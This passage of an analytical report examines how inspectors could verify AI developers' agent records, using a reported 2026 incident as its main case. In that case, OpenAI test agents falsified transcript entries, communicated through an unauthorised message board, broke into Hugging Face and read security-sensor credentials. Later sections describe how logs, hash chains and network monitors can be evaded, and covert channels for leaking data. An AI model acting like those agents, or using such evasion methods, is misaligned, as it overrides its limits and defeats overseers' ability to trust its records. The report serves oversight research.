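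The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they could not have asked about the sentence. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to identify the log that its graders and monitors use and compare it with the affected transcripts entry by entry. An inspector facing the same conflict would want to compare the two directly.

The false entries were few, but they weaken the assumption that an agent's recorded actions are more reliable evidence than its own statements. A recorded result was sometimes false, while the agent's reasoning accurately described what it was trying to do. The agents did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. If a developer had removed the reasoning to protect trade secrets, outsiders would have found the false entries harder to explain.

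The investigators expect the real share of affected transcripts to be somewhat above 7%. They also considered whether an agent could have falsified a transcript without leaving any evidence. They argue that, if so, they would expect to see some moderately sophisticated attempts too, and they saw none. The argument is sensible, but it relies on AI readers that had already missed some of the simpler cases.

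### Other records of the same events

Several other systems recorded parts of the incident.

| Record | What it contributed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Actions and reasoning from about 1,300 runs | Missing times, lost activity, some false entries |
| Message board on the package server | Messages and files, including many from periods missing from the transcripts | Any agent could post under any name |
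| OpenAI's network and identity alerts | Signs of unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Little information about its purpose |
| Hugging Face's security logs | Actions on machines that OpenAI did not control | No access to the agents' tasks or reasoning |

The message board and the transcripts were most informative together. A name on a message didn't prove who had written it, and on July 13 one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began signing their messages digitally. By the end of the day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages, though at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators could usually identify the real author by finding the command that had posted the message.

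Transcripts also help explain entries whose purpose is unclear. OpenAI's timeline dates the first message on the rebuilt server to 16:01 UTC on July 8, while Wijk and colleagues date the first message on the main board to about 23:00. They report that the agent that started the board had been creating test entries for about seven hours before it realised that other agents might read them. The 16:01 entry may have been one of those tests, which would be hard to distinguish from messages using the server's contents alone.

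An earlier board, which agents had used before July, disappeared when OpenAI rebuilt the server on July 6. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild, but OpenAI had preserved the old server's storage, and the company's timeline includes files and messages from April and May. An inspector should therefore ask for backups before accepting that a deleted record no longer exists.

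Hugging Face's records came from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a system using language models to sort security data first detected the break-in. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It later released a timeline of the incident that Willison called "extremely detailed".

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop its tests. It announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had saved in an outside storage account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. During its investigation,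 Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account.

Neither company's records were enough alone. Hugging Face could list the actions on its machines but could not identify the test that had prompted them, and OpenAI had the transcripts but had not recognised what they contained. The two sets of records matched, which was strong evidence because separate organisations had collected them. An inspector could rarely count on having a second organisation's records. A break-in gives the victim a reason to keep and study its logs, but a banned training experiment might never touch another organisation's computers.

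### Warnings before July 19

OpenAI had received several earlier warnings.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know about the board |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged a scan of the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
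| July 5 | An alert followed an outage of the package server | Staff rebuilt the server and paused some tests; cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual identity-related requests | Staff began stopping the tests the same day |

Staff investigated the June 27 alert, linked the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call team still advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Agents kept using the server so heavily that it failed a week later.

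After the outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the server. They closed the route the agents had used, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents. Different people at the company therefore held different parts of the evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings.

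The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. By then, more than eight days had passed since the agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI fully blocked new runs by July 20.

Throughout this time, the transcripts contained much clearer evidence than the alerts. Agents wrote openly about cheating and about attacking a company unrelated to their tasks. OpenAI already had software that monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents, but had not extended that monitoring to tests such as ExploitGym.

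OpenAI believes that the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how explicit the agents were. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning about this incident, so the monitor's success here is weak evidence that it would catch a different one. OpenAI also doesn't report how many harmless runs the monitor would have flagged over the same period. If there were many, staff might dismiss a genuine alert, as they did on June 27.

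The problem began before July. After the incident, OpenAI used its reasoning monitors to review millions of earlier runs. It found that agents in one training run that contributed to the research model had shared data through unauthorised channels increasingly often as training went on. OpenAI had enough records to discover this trend in August but had not looked for it in May or June.

Inspectors could face the same problem. A developer could keep complete transcripts and hand them over on request, but an inspector who received millions of them months later might not learn of a violation until it was over. To judge how well a developer watches its own agents, an inspector would need the transcripts and would also need to know which alerts the developer received, who read them and why they decided to continue.

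### Monitoring after the incident

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to the training and testing of its frontier models, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. The system is supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and to page someone at any hour in the most serious cases. If the responders can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, the team on call on June 27 would probably have had to stop the test, because the activity it had found was real.

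The company is also adding records that don't depend on the agents' scaffolds. One is a common standard of *platform-level monitoring* for all its research environments. This covers user identities and permissions, network traffic, and the software that manages machines and jobs. Before the incident, monitoring varied more between environments, so activity that raised an alert in one might have gone unnoticed in another.

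OpenAI is also installing more sensors on the machines to detect unusual programs and attempts to gain extra privileges. These sensors are a form of host-level tracing and will need protection from the agents. On July 19, between the alert and the shutdown, agents read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used those credentials to interfere with the sensors.

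Both kinds of monitoring are designed to detect agents that break OpenAI's rules. An experiment that OpenAI had approved but a treaty prohibited might involve no unusual network traffic, stolen credentials or extra privileges, so the sensors could record the programs it ran without raising an alert.

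## Proposals for letting outsiders check the records

The results of OpenAI's new monitoring go to OpenAI itself. Outsiders could rely on records like these only if the developer handed them over and the inspectors had a reason to believe them. Several of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue would use scaffold records for such outside checks.

The simplest proposal is recordkeeping with disclosure on request. A developer keeps a record of its important activities, such as code changes, computing jobs and meeting notes, and submits the parts that an inspector asks for. Similarly, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare relevant activities and give inspectors access to facility records. Scher thinks that developers would accept this more readily than resident auditors, but that it would provide weaker evidence. Scher informally ranks it tenth among 12 mechanisms for monitoring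 declared organisations. An inspector could check the records against publicly visible events such as product releases. For example, if a developer released a much better model after a year in which its records listed only maintenance, it would need to explain the discrepancy.

AI-assisted code review comes first in the same ranking. A model would screen all of a developer's production and research code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents. It could report only what matters for compliance, such as the presence of a new training algorithm, without showing the file to a person. ResearchGym's auditing agent read a run for 59 cents, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Scher is more concerned about inspectors having to confirm that the right review happened every time it should have. A developer could keep some code away from the reviewer or replace the reviewer with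 a weaker model. The reviewing model might also miss things, be tricked by something in the code, or sabotage the check.

The third mechanism is software that classifies the text going into and out of AI models. Many AI companies already use it to catch prohibited uses, so Scher expects that adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to an outsider that the classifiers cover all of a company's inference would be much harder.

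Scher also suggests that developers register their research plans in advance. An inspector could then compare the plans with the orchestrator's journal, and a developer who launched an unregistered project would find it harder to call the launch a misunderstanding.

None of this would help with a secret data center, which Scher would rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find.

### Hash chains

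Many proposals for trustworthy logs use a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Here is an invented chain with three entries and shortened hashes:

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, agent starts job 501, a routine test | – | 3f9a |
| 2 | 11:00, job 501 ends | 3f9a | c41e |
| 3 | 11:05, agent starts job 502 | c41e | 77b2 |

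Each hash covers both the contents of the entry and the previous hash:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, e_n),$$

where *e<sub>n</sub>* is the content of entry *n* and *H* is the function that computes the hash. Suppose someone later changes the time in entry 1. Its hash becomes, say, 8d05, but entry 2 still contains 3f9a, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. Correcting entry 2 changes its hash too, which breaks the link to entry 3.

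A developer that controls the whole log can recalculate all three hashes, and the new chain will pass the check. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log for AI agents that work on genome design, explains that detecting this requires an outside party to hold the latest hash. The outside party should also hold the number of entries, because a chain is still valid after its last entries are deleted. Without that information, an inspector could not tell that someone had deleted entry 3. A developer that sent its latest hash to an inspector once a day could still rewrite anything it had logged since the last delivery.

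Even with an outside copy, the chain does not show that entry 1 was true when the software wrote it. If job 501 was a banned training run, the chain protects the false label. It would have protected the false entries that OpenAI's agents wrote in July 2026 just as well as the true ones. The chain also would not show that a job 503 ran if the software never wrote an entry for it.

Designers of these logs often acknowledge their limits. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists completeness as "an explicit non-goal", and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that storing hashes on a blockchain does not automatically prove that a record is truthful. *Mandato* (2026) makes the stronger claim that an auditor can verify "completeness and integrity" without trusting the operator. This can hold only for actions that passed through Mandato's own software, because an action that bypassed it would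 leave no record to verify.

### A record that someone else writes

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. In a given month, a developer's agents might run two permitted training jobs, or they might run those two plus a banned job that they leave out of the log. The signed log is identical in both cases, so an auditor using a rule based only on the log must reach the same verdict and can never safely conclude that the developer complied. Proving a violation is easier, because one authenticated record of a banned job is enough.

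Zhao recommends settling four things before anyone opens the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim "Our agents do no restricted research" is too broad to meet this standard, but an auditor could check a narrower one, such as "every training job that agents started on this cluster in March used a method on version 3 of the approved list". If a necessary log is missing, the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor reports the missing log as a separate problem. Zhao illustrates the method with invented emails and has not tested it.

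Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the proof experimentally in *Hearsay*. They first examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They then added a hash chain to the log of Aider, a coding agent, and made Aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

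A second program, outside the agent's scaffold, recorded all traffic with the model, every process that started and every file that changed. The researchers compared this ledger with the scaffold's log. They treated anything found only in the ledger as missing from the log, and anything found only in the log as invented or altered. The comparison found all 28 false records. In a later test, with the rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations.

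It also found a fault that nobody had planted. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the widely used scaffold SWE-agent rejected the reply without recording either the reply or the rejection, but the saved log still looked complete.

AI readers did much worse without the ledger. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of altered records but also 42% of unaltered ones.

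These runs lasted seven minutes at most, so the method hasn't been tested on research that runs for days. The ledger also records which programs ran and whether they reported failure, but not everything they printed. Its reliability depends on an honest operator. To detect an operator rewriting the ledger, Dai and colleagues compared it with the model provider's own copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched. That check would offer little protection at OpenAI or Anthropic, where the same company runs the agents, the servers and the model. An inspector there would need a second record from equipment that the company doesn't control.

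### Comparing launches with metered use

Meters on the accelerators could give inspectors a record to compare with an orchestrator's journal. Suppose the jobs in the journal account for 9,000 accelerator-hours in one month (one accelerator-hour is one chip in use for one hour), but the meters show 10,000. The inspector then knows that 1,000 hours need an explanation. Some jobs may be missing from the journal, or a recorded job may have run longer than the journal shows.

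A match would be less informative than a gap. All the figures below are invented:

| What the developer did | Hours in the journal | Hours on the meters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded every job correctly | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Left out jobs that used 1,000 hours | 9,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded every accelerator job, but not its agents' work on CPUs | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Recorded a banned 1,000-hour job as a routine test | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
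| Left out a 1,000-hour job and added 1,000 hours to permitted ones | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

The inspector could catch the last trick by comparing each job with the meters on the chips it supposedly used, since some of those chips would have been idle or busy at the wrong times. Measurement error could still hide small jobs, because a 1% error would cover 100 hours, enough for 1,200 five-minute experiments.

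### Committing to scaffolds and sampling their traffic

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a more ambitious design. It assumes that two rival states have signed an agreement and that each expects the other to cheat and spy. Some of its example rules would require developers to report their models and scaffolds, commit to them cryptographically, and get approval before using an AI system, even inside the company. To commit to a scaffold, a developer would give an independent body a hash of the scaffold's code and keep the code secret.

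If a developer later showed an inspector a scaffold with full logging, the inspector could check whether its hash matched the one on file. The match would not prove that this was the scaffold the agents had used, so the design also collects evidence from the network:

1. Devices called *network taps* copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers and compute hashes of it.
2. The inspector receives only the hashes. The developer keeps the original traffic and a list of what each part supposedly contains.
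3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The developer must put the matching originals into an isolated set of computers inside its own data center.
4. Those computers check the originals against the hashes and rerun the model on the same inputs to see whether it produces the same outputs.
5. *Inspector agents*, AI models that act as auditors, look for disallowed use. Computers built by different parties must reach the same verdict before any result leaves.

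A developer that can't produce a matching original fails the check outright.

Network taps could be valuable for checking research agents. If the scaffold and the model run on different machines, the traffic between them crosses a tapped link, so the inspector gets evidence of the prompts, tool calls and returned results regardless of what the scaffold logged. The taps would miss programs run on the scaffold's own CPU unless their output crossed that link.

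Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction *p* of requests break the rules and the inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of picking at least one violation is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 0.1% of requests are violations, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of picking at least one. A small research project inside a large company would probably make up a much smaller share of requests. The draft's online version, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that handles about 17 billion requests a day. One in a million of those would be 17,000 a day, roughly what two agents would send if each called a model every ten seconds around the clock. In a single day, 3,000 checks would have a 0.3% chance of picking one of those 17,000 requests. Repeating the checks daily for a year would raise the chance to about two in three. Inspectors could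 improve the odds by sampling more heavily from machines that serve research agents, if they knew which those were.

The draft relies on deterrence more than on catching every violation. A state that wants to cheat in secret should hold back if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught exceeds what it expects to gain. A commenter on the online version objected that this fails if inspector agents raise many false alarms, because a cheating state could persuade the other side to ignore the alarms. If the agents wrongly flagged 1% of permitted requests, the 3,000 daily checks would raise about 30 false alarms a day and, in the example above, catch one real violation every 11 months.

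Another commenter added that a cheater could make its violations look like the usual false alarms instead of avoiding the samples. The same commenter pointed out that Cankaya had not answered the original objection. Cankaya did reply to doubts about whether reruns would reproduce a model's outputs exactly, arguing that they usually do under fixed conditions. The critic accepted this for inference but not for training.

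The draft had anticipated part of the problem. It calls for tests to learn what typical false alarms look like, and for an agreed procedure in which the developer discloses more and more until both sides can tell a fault from a violation. It leaves others to design that procedure. The objection is weak when the rule is a list of approved models, since a rerun can determine which model produced an output. It is much more serious for research restrictions, because a permitted experiment and a banned one may differ only in what the developer plans to do with the result.

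### Hashing everything that crosses the boundary

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes the capture device in more detail. In its design, neither the developer nor the inspector has to trust the other's processors. The device sits where a data center's network meets the outside world and hashes the contents of all traffic in both directions. The hashes travel to the inspector over an optical fibre, and a passive splitter divides the light so that the developer gets an identical copy and can confirm that the fibre carries nothing else. The device also overwrites parts of network messages that could conceal information, using random numbers that both sides help to generate.

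The device is meant to stop the results of hidden work from getting out, but it does not directly prevent the work. If the scaffold, the model and the training jobs all run inside the boundary, the prompts, tool calls and test scores never cross it. Agents could carry out a campaign like the one Zhou and colleagues ran, and the device might hash only the first instruction and the final report. If the scaffold runs outside the cluster, each call to the model crosses the boundary and gets hashed. A developer could therefore leave less evidence by moving its scaffold inside the cluster.

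Cankaya and colleagues suggest an indirect way to rule out hidden work. If the developer can reproduce enough of its declared work, the inspector may become confident that the chips had no time for anything else. This is similar to comparing 9,000 and 10,000 hours, but with better evidence that the declared jobs ran. It would not rule out hidden work on CPUs inside the boundary.

Some information could still leak out. Small numerical variations in a model's outputs could hide about a tenth of a bit per token. Across 200,000 busy GPUs, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact reruns could prevent most of this leakage. A developer could also send signals by faking hardware failures, at about 1,000 bits a day. That is far too slow to steal a large model, but it is enough to send a 125-character sentence each day. Scher notes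 that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge. The device is therefore better suited to containing models than discoveries.

Nobody has yet shown that the full device works. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, they estimate that the developer would need to store up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center, and compression could sharply reduce that cost.

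### What the law requires

No AI developer has any of these systems, so an inspector today would depend on whatever records the law requires developers to keep. As of December 2026, the main AI laws in force in the EU and the United States do not expressly require developers to keep transcripts of internal research agents.

The EU's AI Act comes closest. Article 12 requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires the logs to be kept for at least six months. *Right to History* (2026) gives August 2026 as the start date, but the EU has since postponed it. According to Zhao, the logging duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for one group of high-risk uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that these rules do not automatically cover a tool a company used to develop another product,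 and that the Act does not specify a log of agent sessions.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers AI that a developer uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls the question open, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that unreleased models are exempt. Even if the Act covers an internal model, that alone would not require the developer to record each agent's work.

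California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) notes that the law does not define "internal use" or expressly require developers to carry out the assessments. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027.

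Two proposals in Washington would go further. A framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would make developers disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Under *The Frontier Act* (2026), a House bill published by Rep. Trahan's office, licensed outside bodies would assess the safety frameworks and practices of the largest developers. Neither proposal is law. Companies might meet a disclosure requirement by publishing statistics like OpenAI's, without giving outsiders access to the records behind them.

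Technical standards could fill some of the gap, depending on what they require records to include. Zhao examines a draft internet standard for agents that requires audit records to be tamper-evident. The minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. A research agent's records could therefore meet the minimum by showing that the agent used a shell, without showing the command.

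### Secrecy and privacy

An inspector who read a rival country's transcripts to check for new training methods would learn any methods they contained. Cankaya's design therefore keeps the originals in the developer's building and releases little more than a verdict. Nuclear inspectors have used the same idea in a system called CIVET, which analyses radiation readings from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passes. An inspector's computer could still be rigged to leak secrets one bit at a time by failing some checks, so Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on the number of faults.

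Hashes can leak information too, because an inspector with the hash of a short message could hash likely messages until one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover meaningful text of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

Other designs are meant to protect the people whose words end up in the logs. *Mandato* can replace sensitive values with hashes, and the operator can reveal the originals later if it has kept them. *aiAuthZ* (2026) erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the chain still passes its check. An inspector who arrived after the erasure could confirm that an agent had acted and what the system had decided, but might no longer be able to read the instruction that explained why. An agreement would have to take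 the timing of inspections into account when setting the retention period.

Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher's preferred safeguard is to have software do the first reading and pass only suspicious cases to people. The privacy this protects depends on how many false alarms the software raises. At 30 a day, people would read about 11,000 flagged passages a year from a single developer, nearly all of them from permitted work.
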